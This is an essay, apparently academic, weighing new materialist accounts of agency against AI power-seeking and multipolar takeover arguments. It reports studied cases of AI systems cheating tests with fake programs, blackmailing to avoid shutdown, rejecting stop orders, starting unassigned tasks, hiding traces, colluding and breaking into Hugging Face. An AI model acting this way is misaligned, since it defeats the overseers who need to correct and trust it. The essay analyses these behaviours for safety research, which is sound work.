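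What a model writes about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it will do a job. In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), GPT-5 mini failed to compile a piece of database software on a Linux machine, then read the tests and wrote a fake program that gave the answers they checked for. Cheating on a test is a long way from disempowering humanity, as Thorstad would no doubt reply, but he has at least identified a premise that evidence like this can support or undermine, whereas pointing out that the argument resembles a myth identifies no such premise.

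### Was it only predicting text?

In the 2025 experiment that the article dismisses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive at a simulated company to avoid being shut down. In later tests on 16 models, blackmail rates were as high as 96 per cent.

Calling this text prediction is partly right, and Anthropic's explanation is similar. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) returned to the behaviour a year later in *Teaching Claude Why*. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that the company mainly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic responded by writing training stories in which fictional AI characters in similar predicaments chose differently and explained why, and every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero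 on the test.

But "text prediction" describes only how a model produces its output, not what happens to the output afterwards. If the scaffold gives the model an email account, a threat that would be dialogue in a story reaches a real person. The models that broke into Hugging Face also worked by producing text. OpenAI disclosed that incident about five weeks after the article appeared, so the article could not have addressed it.

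Models in the 16-model test also blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the scenario as real, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). One would expect the reverse if they had been playing a part for the testers. The paper also describes a study of ten models in which an outside channel for raising concerns cut the blackmail rate from about 39 per cent to 1 per cent. A new materialist could fairly cite this as evidence that a model's surroundings shape what it does. But the blackmail is still an action, just as people's behaviour is still action even though they behave better when they have somewhere to complain.

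Anthropic's explanation raises another difficulty for the article. If stories about evil machines helped to make models behave badly, then the apocalyptic narrative is one cause of the danger, and Latour would have to count the stories as actants. Showing that they are stories would then be a reason to examine the models' behavior more closely.

### What leaves no trace

Latour held that an agency that makes no difference and leaves no trace is not an agency, and that anyone who insists without proof that a hidden actor is at work is engaged in conspiracy theory. He notes that even Hamlet had to hear something behind the curtain before he could detect Polonius. The article discusses this demand for observable traces along with a criticism of it by the social theorist Barry.

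The Hamlet example shows that Latour's rule is wrong as a claim about what exists, because Polonius was already behind the curtain, listening, before he made a sound. The rule is still sensible advice about what a researcher may assert, and it would have spared people many bad theories about secret forces.

When applied to AI, Latour's rule works worst in the cases that matter most. Companies decide which records to keep and who may read them, so an outside sociologist may find no trace of something an engineer could quickly look up. A system may also have a reason to hide what it does. Azarm and colleagues give the example of a system deleting its command history. Under Latour's rule, the better an AI agent concealed its actions this way, the less it would count as an actor.

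*How Better to Register the Agency of Things* (Latour, 2024) repeats the lesson of Pasteur's grey substance with a pad of cotton. People see the cotton absorb water on a laboratory bench and only afterwards call it "hydrophilic". Latour is right that people learn these things in that order, but the name is useful because they can also use it to predict how the next pad will behave before it touches water.

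### What the new definition gains

The article can accommodate that dry pad because it defines power-seeking as a propensity, and a system can have a propensity to extend its program of action before it has done so. This definition doesn't depend on Latour's strict view that an actor is nothing beyond its present alliances, so a new materialist can use it to discuss what a chatbot would do with more users or more computing power.

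Accepting propensities also removes one of the article's objections to the risk argument, that it is about the future. Carlsmith also asks what systems tend to do in conditions they have not yet met. The remaining disagreement is about which propensities AI systems have, and reading the argument as myth doesn't help settle that.

The definition includes data centres and missiles. Carlsmith would ask whether software in a data centre was planning to acquire more computers. The broader definition also covers the building, which ties a region's electricity and water to its own operation even if nothing inside it plans. Someone who lives nearby may well care more about the electricity and water than about the software's plans.

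Carlsmith's approach could also miss a middle case. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its users' approval, and the chatbot comes to flatter them. The users stay longer and produce more data, which the company uses to train the next version. The flattery can spread without the chatbot or anyone at the company planning it. Carlsmith mentions that pathogens and computer viruses are optimised for copying themselves but lack the kind of agency he has in mind. The flattering chatbot is a little like them, and the article gives critics a reason to study it before it can plan anything.

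### Seeking and growing

"Seek" is an odd word to add to Latour's list because seeking requires an aim, which the seeker can fail to achieve. A door can allow people through without having any aim. The article's definition includes gaining ability or control, but it gives no way to tell whether an actor extends itself for the sake of that gain or only gains as a result of extending itself.

Under the new materialist definition, a forest fire seems to qualify as power-seeking, because it has a propensity to extend what it does in a way that increases its ability to do it. When it burns one valley, the heat dries the trees in the next, so it can burn those too. Carlsmith explicitly excludes forest fires and thermostats because they don't use a model of the world to plan for the outcomes they cause. Firefighters can therefore dig a trench without worrying that the fire will plan a way around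 it. His main contrast is with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up".

A chatbot can grow the way the fire does. It gains users if people recommend it to their friends and loses them if a better rival appears, and it does nothing in response. The company that owns it may respond by cutting its price, buying more processors or copying the rival. In that case, the company is the part of the network that seeks power, and the chatbot is a tool it uses. Calling the chatbot power-seeking hides this difference between the chatbot and the company, which a regulator would need to know about.

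The objection doesn't require power-seeking to belong to a single machine. Carlsmith allows a planner to consist of many interacting systems, none of which plans by itself. A network could therefore seek power even in his sense, if the network as a whole chose its actions based on where they would lead. Adding that condition to the article's definition would exclude the fire, but also many of the chatbots, data centres and missiles it was meant to cover. It would probably be better to use separate words for growth and seeking.

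### Counting what goes beyond the task

Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking more narrowly, so that they can measure it. A model seeks power if it acquires resources, evades oversight or resists termination beyond what its task requires. Seven models worked as system administrators in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a Linux machine, on runs of ten tasks. In one task, the model had to create an account that could only read log files. It would count as power-seeking if the model also gave itself unrestricted control of the machine.

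Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models, also acted as the judge. Across 2,800 tasks it flagged 51 cases, and people confirmed 40 of them, or about 1.4 per cent of the tasks. Corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to about 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge flagged every run in which the researchers told a model to acquire extra privileges, so it could detect the behaviour. Threatening to terminate the models didn't raise the average rate, but harder tasks were associated with more power-seeking. Models that took 16 to 20 turns on a task showed it nearly nine times as often as those that finished within five.

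The two definitions classify some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's cases differently. After finishing a task, the model would start the next one in the queue before anyone had assigned it, guessing from the title what the job involved. This is plausibly power-seeking on the *Thesis Eleven* definition, because the model extended its program of action, but not on Carlsmith's unless the model was seeking more control. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this behavior to hallucination. Google Research helped fund their study, which is a reason to check such a lenient reading of a Google model, but the reading has to be judged on the transcripts. In one, the model simply writes that it has finished and will now begin the next task.

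The low rates of power-seeking also depend on leaving out the models' refusals to stop work. Partway through, the researchers sent a security alert, with the correct code, ordering the model to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. The researchers scored this separately as resistance to goal modification, although their own list of signs of power-seeking includes resisting shutdown or oversight. The models' stated reason was that the message might be fake, which a cautious human administrator might also say. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed order instead. Sending it one would be a good test, since a model that was only being careful should then stop.

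### The mathematics of June 2026

The article also says that language models are ill suited to open mathematical problems without human help. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three months after the article appeared. Staff directed the effort but did not supply the proof.

The definition of power-seeking doesn't depend on the claim about mathematics, because it applies to things that can't do mathematics at all. The article's account of how chatbots draw in users, data and computing power doesn't depend on it either. If anything, more capable chatbots should draw in more of all three. The article's request that critics pay attention to this ordinary accumulation is still a good one.

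The contrast in its title is harder to defend. Treating a system that plans its way to power as fantasy and the growth of chatbots as reality would be reasonable if language models could do little without people guiding each step, but the proof shows otherwise. It doesn't show that any system seeks power. Azarm and colleagues give better grounds for doubting that than any evidence about mathematics, because the models they tested could have taken more control than they needed and rarely did. But those models were already old by the end of 2026, and no task lasted longer than 25 turns.

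## Which accounts of nonhuman agency keep goals in view?

A theorist can reject human privilege and still distinguish a chatbot that spreads because people like it from one that plans to spread. N. Katherine Hayles, whose term "cognizer" covers organisms and some machines, has worked on such a distinction for more than a decade. The new materialist Tony Sampson has argued with her about it in print. The biologist Michael Levin, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, and the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman draw the distinction differently.

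### Hayles's line between cognizers and everything else

Hayles built *Unthought* (2017) on a definition that Electronic Book Review's *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities* (2018) quotes: "Cognition is a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning." Interpreting, in her sense, means choosing between at least two courses of action, though by choice she does not mean free will. A tree chooses when it moves its leaves to catch more sun, even though the behaviour comes from its genes, but a glacier can't choose a sunny plain over a shady valley.

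*Can Computers Create Meanings?* (Hayles, 2019) also uses "meaning" in a modest sense, defining a signal's meaning by what an organism does in response. When autumn temperatures fall, a tree withdraws its sap and drops its leaves, which suits a winter that hasn't yet arrived. Interpretations can also be wrong, as when a bacterium swims towards apparent food and finds a toxin. Bennett's concept of trajectories doesn't allow for such mistakes.

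By this definition, all living things and many technical systems are cognizers, while stones, glaciers and storms are not. Cognizers don't have to be conscious, and Hayles reserves the word "thinking" for those that are. Cognition can also be spread across several participants. *Cognition Everywhere* (Hayles, 2014) describes termites that follow simple rules and scent trails and together build a mound that protects the colony. Hayles wrote that the mound has an "intention toward" protecting the colony, and that material processes on their own have no such intention.

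Hayles's definition sets a low threshold, though. *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* (Hayles 2019) discusses "Taroko Gorge", a program by Nick Montfort that fills the slots of a landscape poem with randomly selected nouns and verbs. Hayles credits the computer with a belief that the screen will respond, a desire to fulfil the program's functions and an intention to run its commands. But the program would select words in the same way if the screen were unplugged, so its selections don't serve a goal. A tree, by contrast, moves its leaves if the light moves. Kenton and colleagues' test, whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects, separates these cases better than Hayles's definition does.

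Hayles's best example is a vision system that engineers proposed in 2005 for docking with a free-flying satellite. It estimates the satellite's position from camera images, builds a description of the scene, interprets what is happening and makes a plan to reach its current goal. Other automated systems followed detailed scripts and couldn't cope with surprises, but this one could look for another approach if the satellite started to spin. Hayles sees two purposes here, the system's aim of docking and its users' aim of keeping astronauts out of danger.

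The anthropologist Terrence Deacon would object that the first purpose belongs to the programmers and the machine only carries it out. Hayles agrees that computers aren't autonomous in the way organisms are, but denies that only autonomous things can be cognitive. In her view, Deacon holds everything that came later to the conditions under which cognition first evolved. Hayles has the stronger argument, because where a goal came from doesn't determine whether something is pursuing it. A sheepdog, for example, pursues aims that come largely from breeders and a farmer.

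Hayles is less careful about what a machine's goal is. She describes computational systems as directed toward "purposes that their designs enable and that (presumably) benefit the humans interacting with them". Engineers write down the goal of a docking system, so their documents are a good guide to it, but a trained model's design documents may not be a good guide to its goal. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to break into Hugging Face to pass a test. Anyone applying Hayles's account to such models has to infer their goals from what they do when circumstances change, not from what their makers intended.

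### Cognitive assemblages and Sampson's storm

Hayles welcomed new materialism. After the humanities had spent years concentrating on language, she wrote, it came like "bursts of oxygen to a fatigued brain". But she objects that it leaves out consciousness and cognition. Both emerge from material processes, so a theorist who ignores them also ignores some of the most remarkable things matter does. She also finds the new materialists' talk of "force" imprecise, because it mixes kinds of force that scientists carefully distinguish.

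Hayles keeps the word "assemblage" but ranks its parts. A cognitive assemblage is a shifting collection of people, machines, energy and materials through which information circulates. Its cognizers, Hayles writes, "direct, use, and interpret the material forces on which the assemblage ultimately depends". *Unthought Meets The Assemblage Brain*, a published conversation between Hayles and Sampson (2018), discusses a busy airport, where controllers, pilots and computers exchange information quickly enough to land the planes safely. The passengers belong to the assemblage too, but they see little of it beyond the approaching runway.

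Sampson answers that new materialists have demoted consciousness, not forgotten it, partly because some neuroscientists think the body starts to respond before conscious awareness. Sampson (2020), in *Affect, Cognition and the Neurosciences*, also accuses Hayles of replacing a human-centred view with a brain-centred one, "a neurocentric posthumanities". He says she starts from a theory of how consciousness arises from neurons and includes plants and algorithms because they resemble it. His own assemblages include the weather, and he is willing to speak of a "nonintentional" decision when warmer seas change a storm's direction. In *Nonconscious Affect*, he adds that Hayles leaves matter "inert and deadened" by taking noncognizers out of the assemblage.

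That last charge misdescribes Hayles, since her assemblages contain energy and materials, but it does point to a problem with the word "direct". If a storm floods the control tower, the water may determine what happens at the airport that day although no cognizer is directing it. The 2003 blackout also spread through equipment that nobody was directing. Hayles could accept both cases by claiming only that cognizers are the parts of an assemblage that select, not that they are always the most powerful parts.

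The storm's "decision" is harder to defend. If a change of direction were enough to count as a decision, the bends in a river would count too. Forecasters can predict a storm's turn from winds and temperatures, and they learn nothing more by supposing that it had two tracks to choose from.

Sampson suspects that if a computer did develop intentions of its own, people wouldn't recognise them by comparing them with their own. Someone who looked only for familiar motives, such as a fear of death, might miss an AI system that had an unfamiliar goal. But if an experimenter disturbs a system in different ways and it keeps restoring the same state, she has evidence of a goal, even if that goal is unfamiliar to her.

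### Anna Karenina and her bacteria

In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), Hayles places human cognition among the cognition of other living things and of computers, in what she calls an integrated cognitive framework. She asks what each kind of cognizer can register and respond to, and calls this its *umwelt*, a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. Larsen's (2026) review, also titled *Bacteria to AI*, quotes Hayles's claim that "all biological life forms have cognitive capabilities".

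One of Hayles's cases is gene editing. Bacteria copy pieces of DNA from viruses that attack them and use the copies to recognise and destroy the same viruses later. Scientists have turned this mechanism into a tool for repairing faulty genes, including the one behind sickle cell anaemia. According to *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, a review for the British Society for Literature and Science, Hayles treats the result as a joint achievement of human and bacterial cognition. That seems fair as an account of who contributed what, but the bacteria contributed a skill without sharing the scientists' goal of curing sickle cell anaemia.

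In *When We Became Posthuman*, Hayles told Damiani (2025) that nonhuman cells in the body outnumber human ones by about ten to one, though more recent estimates put the numbers roughly equal. A host together with its microbes is a holobiont, and Hayles thinks these microbes heavily influence decisions people regard as their own. She still treats the individual as an agent. When Tolstoy's Anna Karenina throws herself in front of a train, all her symbionts die with her, "so you have to say she makes that decision as an individual".

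The deaths of the bacteria don't quite prove this, because a cause need not benefit from its effects. Microbes could darken a person's mood in a way that harmed them both. The example is more convincing if we ask what would have changed the outcome. Anna wants to punish her lover, Vronsky, and to escape from herself. A kinder letter from him might have kept her off the tracks by changing her reasons, but replacing some of her gut bacteria probably would not have.

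Hayles concludes that people sometimes act as individuals and sometimes as holobionts. The same could be true of an AI agent. Even if it depends on many other things, something in that grouping may still make decisions as a single unit.

*Bacteria to AI* also includes a proposal that could give a machine preferences nobody had put in a prompt. Hayles thinks AI would be more creative if it could refuse commands "based on its own judgment of whether the problem is interesting or not" (quoted in Larsen). An AI system that turned down dull problems in every job would carry that preference from one setting to the next. Hayles also wants regulations to protect people's safety and rights, and a regulator would presumably ask what other preferences the system had.

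### Levin's cognitive light cone

Levin studies how cells build and repair bodies. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) describes tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and other facial organs experimenters had put in the wrong places. The organs moved along unusual paths until they formed a largely normal frog face, and then stopped. In another experiment, a tail grafted onto a salamander's flank slowly turned into a limb. No single cell represents a face or a limb, so Levin attributes the goal of building one to the cells as a group.

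Levin proposes to compare agents, whatever they are made of, by the size of the goals they can pursue. In physics, the light cone of an event includes everything in space and time that a signal from the event could reach. An agent's cognitive light cone contains the events it can "measure, model, and try to affect". In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) count viruses, computer programs, corporations and robots as possible agents. Like William James, they call a system intelligent if it can reach the same goal in more than one way.

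The size of a goal is different from the size of an effect. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* makes a related distinction between the reach of an agent's goals and the range of physical states it can get into. Buried nuclear waste may affect its surroundings for thousands of years, but it has no goals, so its cognitive light cone is empty.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago. Its cone therefore covers a few seconds and a space not much larger than its own body. A dog guards a garden, waits at the door for its owner and buries a bone for later, so its cone might cover a neighbourhood and a few days. Nobody knows exactly how far ahead a dog looks, but it seems unlikely to have goals about what will happen in another town next year.

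An AI agent is much harder to place on the diagram. It can write a plan to cut a city's emissions by 2050 without working to affect them. To apply Levin's definition, we have to find out which distant events would make the agent correct its course. For the models that Arike and colleagues tested as portfolio managers, those events all fell within a simulation of at most 64 steps. Mathematical goals fit the diagram poorly because a proof about fluids has no location. The placement also depends on what we count as the agent. A running copy may stop after an hour while other copies use its notes for months.

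Skill is also a poor guide to the size of the cone. Hayles recounts that the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, was pursuing long-term goals after 19 hours and could beat the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to none after 70 hours. Even then, its goals extended no further than the board and the end of the game.

The cone shows how far ahead an agent's goal reaches but not how long the agent keeps that goal, which is important for the risk arguments. An agent could spend five minutes trying to affect the next thousand years and then move on to another job with another goal. *Cognition spaces* (2026), which Levin co-wrote, compares cells, brains, artificial agents and human–AI collectives along several dimensions, and persistence could be added as another. The frog experiments suggest a way to measure it. An engineer could change an AI agent's tools, instructions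 and task and see whether it returned to the same result.

Levin draws no sharp line at the bottom of the scale. In his *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he answers the objection that thermostats don't have goals by calling simple feedback circuits the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. He finds a minimal form of such activity throughout physics. This is less of a problem for Levin than it would be for Bennett, because Levin can add that a thermostat's goal is only to keep one room at one temperature.

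It is less clear what makes it true that a system has a goal. Levin and Resnik say a system has a goal whenever goal-based tools help predict and control it, and that detecting agency depends on the observer. If they mean that such tools would help a competent investigator, then Anthropic's models had goals in April 2026, even though nobody had noticed their break-ins by then. If they mean that the tools must already be helping somebody, they have the same problem explaining unnoticed action as the constructivists.

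### A plan that no trustee supports

List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) examines when a group of people is an agent in its own right. Their simplest example of an agent is a small robot on a table that looks for cylinders lying on their sides and stands them up. It represents how things are, has something that works like a preference about how they should be, and acts to make them that way. List and Pettit count a group that can do all this as an agent too.

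A group's goals can differ from what most of its members want. Suppose a charity has a rule that it will build a clinic if, and only if, there is enough need, money and staff. Its three trustees vote as follows.

| | Enough need? | Enough money? | Enough staff? | Build the clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Trustee B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Trustee C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
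| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so under its own rule the charity should build. Yet every trustee, correctly applying that rule to their own beliefs, concludes that it shouldn't. This conflict is the discursive dilemma. (The usual version has only two conditions, and a majority of two to one against the conclusion.)

If the trustees vote only on the clinic, the charity rejects it while accepting every reason for building it. If they vote on the conditions and follow the rule, the charity commits to a clinic that none of them would have chosen. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is general. If a procedure gives all members equal weight and settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question, it can't guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers for every combination of consistent individual views.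 A group that wants to stay consistent must therefore be ready to depart from its members' views on some questions.

Once a plan is adopted, the charity can pursue it much as the robot pursues its cylinders. If the builder goes bankrupt, the trustees will find another, even though each privately thinks the clinic is a mistake. Bennett also says that a group can have powers its members lack, but List and Pettit can show step by step where the group's goal comes from.

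The same thing could happen to a team of AI agents. Suppose three agents check whether a risky change to a database is necessary, reversible and approved, and the software running the team takes a majority vote on each question. The team might make the change even though every agent would advise against it overall. A company that tested its agents only one at a time would miss this. Copies of a single model may agree too often for the problem to be common, though differences in their notes could make them disagree.

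List and Pettit would not count every team of agents as a group agent. They would want evidence that something kept a team's judgements and plans consistent over time, and the agents that colluded in OpenAI's hacking tests sometimes worked at cross purposes.

### Flexibility and accountability in different hands

Timaite and Castelle use Enfield and Kockelman's definition of agency to argue that today's AI agents have none. In *Distributed Agency* (2017), Enfield and Kockelman use the same ideas to divide an action among several parties. One party may control the behaviour, another compose it, and a third get the blame.

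Suppose a sales manager asks an AI agent to win back a lost customer. The agent composes an email offering a discount, the scaffold sends it, and the firm is accountable for honouring the price. If the discount annoys existing customers, we can also ask whether the manager or the agent was better placed to anticipate this. We learn much more from separating these roles than from listing everything that contributed. The roles also let us describe what changed when Ethan Mollick had a model draw his map. He no longer composed the details, but he would still be accountable for them if he published it.

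None of these elements is a goal, although composition comes close. The manager clearly wanted the customer back, but the division doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing that result or only producing a plausible email. If the message bounced and the agent looked for another address without being told to, that would be some evidence that it was pursuing the result.

### The same goal in hundreds of jobs

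Suppose again that one set of weights, running in hundreds of unrelated jobs, always tries to get more computing power than it needs. Hayles can describe this as a cognizer that makes the same selection in one assemblage after another. She already allows cognizers to enter and leave assemblages, and in her Anna Karenina example she allows a thing with many dependencies to decide as one. She does give up the equality of all matter, and Sampson is right that storms and stones rank lower in her theory. But she keeps much of the new materialist programme, because the line she draws doesn't separate humans from everything else.

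Levin can also describe the case, and his experiments offer the best way to investigate it. In theory, he gives up very little of Bennett's view of matter, because he finds at least a trace of goal-directedness in all of it. But his purpose is almost the opposite of hers. Bennett hopes that people who see matter as lively will stop trying to conquer it, whereas Levin and Resnik recognise agency partly by how well an observer can "hack the agent to desired outcomes".

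List and Pettit would first ask whether the running copies form a group at all. If the copies never exchange messages or make decisions together, they are hundreds of agents with similar goals, and a company could shut down one without the others responding. If they coordinate, they may be a single agent that can replace a lost member. List and Pettit keep the new materialist idea that an agent need not be a single human being, but they drop nearly everything else in the programme because a thing without representations or preferences doesn't act.

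Enfield and Kockelman have the most difficulty, because their method divides up one action at a time. They could record that the same model composed the bid for computing power in every job, while the people who controlled and answered for it changed. They keep the idea that agency is distributed, but not Bennett's view that a thing can have agency however anyone interprets the result. A record of past actions also doesn't establish what the model would do in its next job. For that, they would need something like DeLanda's capacities, which are real even when unexercised.

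## If no single agent is in charge, where does danger come from and who answers for it?

Some writers on AI safety describe disasters that no single system causes. Every machine does roughly what its owner wants, and people still lose control of their economy and, in the worst version, their lives. A company would not know what to switch off, as it would if one model kept seeking computing power in hundreds of unrelated jobs. Assemblage theory should have the most to offer here, since it was developed to explain effects that no single member of an assemblage plans. But if no single machine or company caused the harm, it is also hard to say who should answer for it.

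### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine causes it. He wants researchers to look for robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to run their course whichever agents carry out each step. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead along the way. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

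In his main story, technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff for them. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated firms, in construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, trade more and more with one another, until this "production web" needs nothing from outside. They stop using banks run by humans, which are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Consumers get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring a legal case, because the main test in antitrust policy is whether consumers are worse off. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these firms for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

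Critch then retells the story with variations. In one, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract the business and stricter countries give way. Each version ends the same way, which Critch attributes to a control loop, a feedback mechanism that keeps a process on course. Here the loop is competitive pressure, which favours faster production and eliminates slower production, whoever is doing it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who contributed to the idea, says that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, explains these processes better than the choices of particular firms do.

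The restaurant example is slightly misleading because everyone in the group presumably wants dinner, whereas nobody in the production web has to want the outcome. Selection can keep the process going without a shared goal. Suppose fully automated firms start with 1 per cent of an industry and grow by 30 per cent a year, while all the others grow by 5 per cent. The automated firms will have half the industry in about 22 years, even if no firm changes its mind about automation. If automation raised growth only from 5 to 6 per cent, the same change would take about 485 years, leaving plenty of time to legislate. The scenario therefore depends heavily on how much a firm loses by keeping people in charge, which economists could try to measure.

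A sceptic might also ask why the software lets the oxygen run out. Software that served the firms' shareholders would presumably protect the air they breathe, so some of it must be pursuing the wrong goal, which is the usual worry about single systems. Critch's wording supports this objection, since he describes the firms' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters that somebody once tuned for productivity. One answer is that a board might order its software to stop asking for approval because rival boards had already done so, even though every board wished that all of them would slow down. The software would then be following orders, and the failure would lie with boards that couldn't reach an agreement. This is believable early in the story but less so near the end, when every shareholder has an overwhelming reason to agree, unless by then the boards can no longer stop anything.

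### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of argument to culture and the state, describing how people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power or even disobeying. It argues that large institutions have served people partly because people control them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions have needed people. A government that depends on workers' taxes and on soldiers' willingness to fight has some reason to keep both groups content, whatever its leaders would prefer. If AI takes over the work and the fighting, that reason weakens. The effects can also reinforce one another, because firms that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and a government that no longer needs many taxpayers has less reason to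 resist.

This argument relies on the testable claim that institutions serve people worse when they need those people less. States funded mainly by oil offer a rough comparison. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can apparently survive depending at least somewhat less on their citizens.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of cases and sorts them by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to fit their actions together, like two polite drivers who keep waving each other through. In conflict, agents with different goals harm one another even though they could all have gained from a deal. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them not to, as the agents in OpenAI's hacking test did when they left one another notes. The paper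 also lists conditions that make such failures more likely, including selection pressure and emergent agency, in which a collection of systems begins to behave like a single agent with goals of its own.

Sometimes danger arises only because the agents are too similar, even though none of them is pursuing anything harmful. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that when copies of a system share a weakness, their shared error looks like agreement. Suppose three checkers each miss one fault in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies with the same blind spot, all three will miss one in ten, and the operator will see three confident approvals each time.

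### What assemblage theory adds

Some computer scientists now want to study such groupings as wholes. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that developers focus too much on what each model can do alone and so underestimate both the abilities and the risks of systems built from several models. Adapting a definition from Kenton and colleagues, they set three conditions for an agent: it must generate actions towards some objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A language model without tools meets the second condition only weakly, but they think that models, tools and people together can meet the conditions much better than the models do alone. The system needs freedom only in choosing means, so people may still supply the objective.

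Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, would go further and study system-level dynamics without relying on the concept of an agent. They call much of agentic AI a "facade" because the underlying systems manipulate arrays of numbers, and words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics. The same is true of a chess program, yet someone who assumes that the program is trying to win can predict its next move without doing the arithmetic. The most useful thing an investigator could know about the models that broke into Hugging Face is that they were looking for test answers, and an account that dropped the concept of an agent would leave that out.

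A new materialist can improve on both proposals by asking what else belongs to the system. Miehling and colleagues include the user, the agents and their tools, and leave everything else to the "environment". Bennett would also ask about the electricity, the water and the rules. In Critch's story, a legal standard that measures harm by its effect on consumers protects the firms as much as any software does. Oxygen and farmland appear only in the last paragraph, when they are running out. Someone taking Bennett's approach would have asked about them much earlier.

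A list of an assemblage's members doesn't show where a process is going. *New materialism and the politics of climate action* (Muldoon, Apostolidis and colleagues, 2025) discusses a book by Lars Tønder that applies new materialism to the melting of Greenland's ice. Tønder's assemblage includes water temperatures, sea currents, migration patterns, microbes, plant growth, the weight of the icecap and "probably many more". Apostolidis calls this a catch-all. He prefers Antonio Gramsci's Marxist theory, which gives intellectuals, leaders and local groups different functions and so can explain how a ruling alliance holds together.

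The AI arguments use incentives, feedback and selection to explain which way a system will move. An incentive explains why the first manager buys the software, feedback explains why that purchase puts pressure on the next manager, and selection explains why firms that refuse eventually disappear. The "emergent" causality that Bennett borrows from Connolly includes some feedback, but she doesn't say which way it will push. Critch's account predicts that a country with strict rules will come under pressure to loosen them, and this could turn out to be false.

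A single system that keeps its own goal is still a worry. Critch says that agent-based and process-based explanations conflict no more than chemistry and biology do. If competition between companies disappeared, a model with a dangerous goal would still have it. The two dangers can also make each other worse. For example, a firm that has stopped reviewing what its software does because it takes too long is unlikely to notice if one system has started working towards a different goal.

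### Does spreading agency hide the culprit?

The most common political complaint about theories of distributed agency is that they make it hard to blame anyone. *Accidental Agents* (Crowley, 2022) collects several versions. Andreas Malm, who writes about fossil fuels and capitalism, accepts that a meteorite makes a difference to the world but calls this "causal impact". He reserves agency for beings with minds, which can project themselves into the future. Alf Hornborg instead draws the line between living and nonliving things, and says that without some such line we can't expose the exploitation behind economic growth. If coal, a steam engine and a mill owner are all actants, the owner's decision to burn the coal starts to look like one contribution among many.

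Two other critics trace the problem to new materialists' interest in ontology, the theory of what exists. Susanne Lettow, who works in the tradition of critical theory, argues that a general account of lively matter overlooks unequal relations between people. Paul Rekret thinks new materialists treat the separation of mind from matter as a mistake in thinking, when it comes from a capitalist society that separates those who plan work from those who carry it out. On his account, correcting the mistake would not change how work is divided.

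Bennett concedes part of the charge in *Vibrant Matter*, where she says that individuals can't bear full responsibility for effects they didn't produce alone. But she thinks they are responsible for how they respond to the assemblages they find themselves in, especially for whether they try to leave those that are likely to do harm. Diana Coole replies that new materialists can still identify agents of the familiar kind, provided that their emergence is "traced and not presumed". Mads Ejsing also defends new materialism against its Marxist critics, arguing that it is compatible with attention to human power and responsibility.

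Crowley adds that the critics have misread their targets. Bennett writes that she can't imagine a society so equal that it would not put vital human needs first. Connolly reserves "complex agency" for humans, and he has taken sides by calling for general strikes across whole regions. Crowley admits, though, that the strikers in Connolly's proposal are all human, so the example doesn't show that a mixed alliance of people and things can act decisively. He also thinks Latour never found room for open conflict. In his own book, Crowley tries to show that political agency can be "both distributed and decisive".

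These replies show that Bennett and Connolly do take humans into account, but they are less help in identifying which humans are responsible. Bennett's question about joining and leaving can help an engineer decide whether to stay at an AI company. It doesn't help Hugging Face, which never joined anything and wants to know who will pay for the damage. Coole's advice to trace contributors is better, but someone who has listed forty of them still needs a rule for deciding which ones owe something.

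### "The network did it" and "the model did it"

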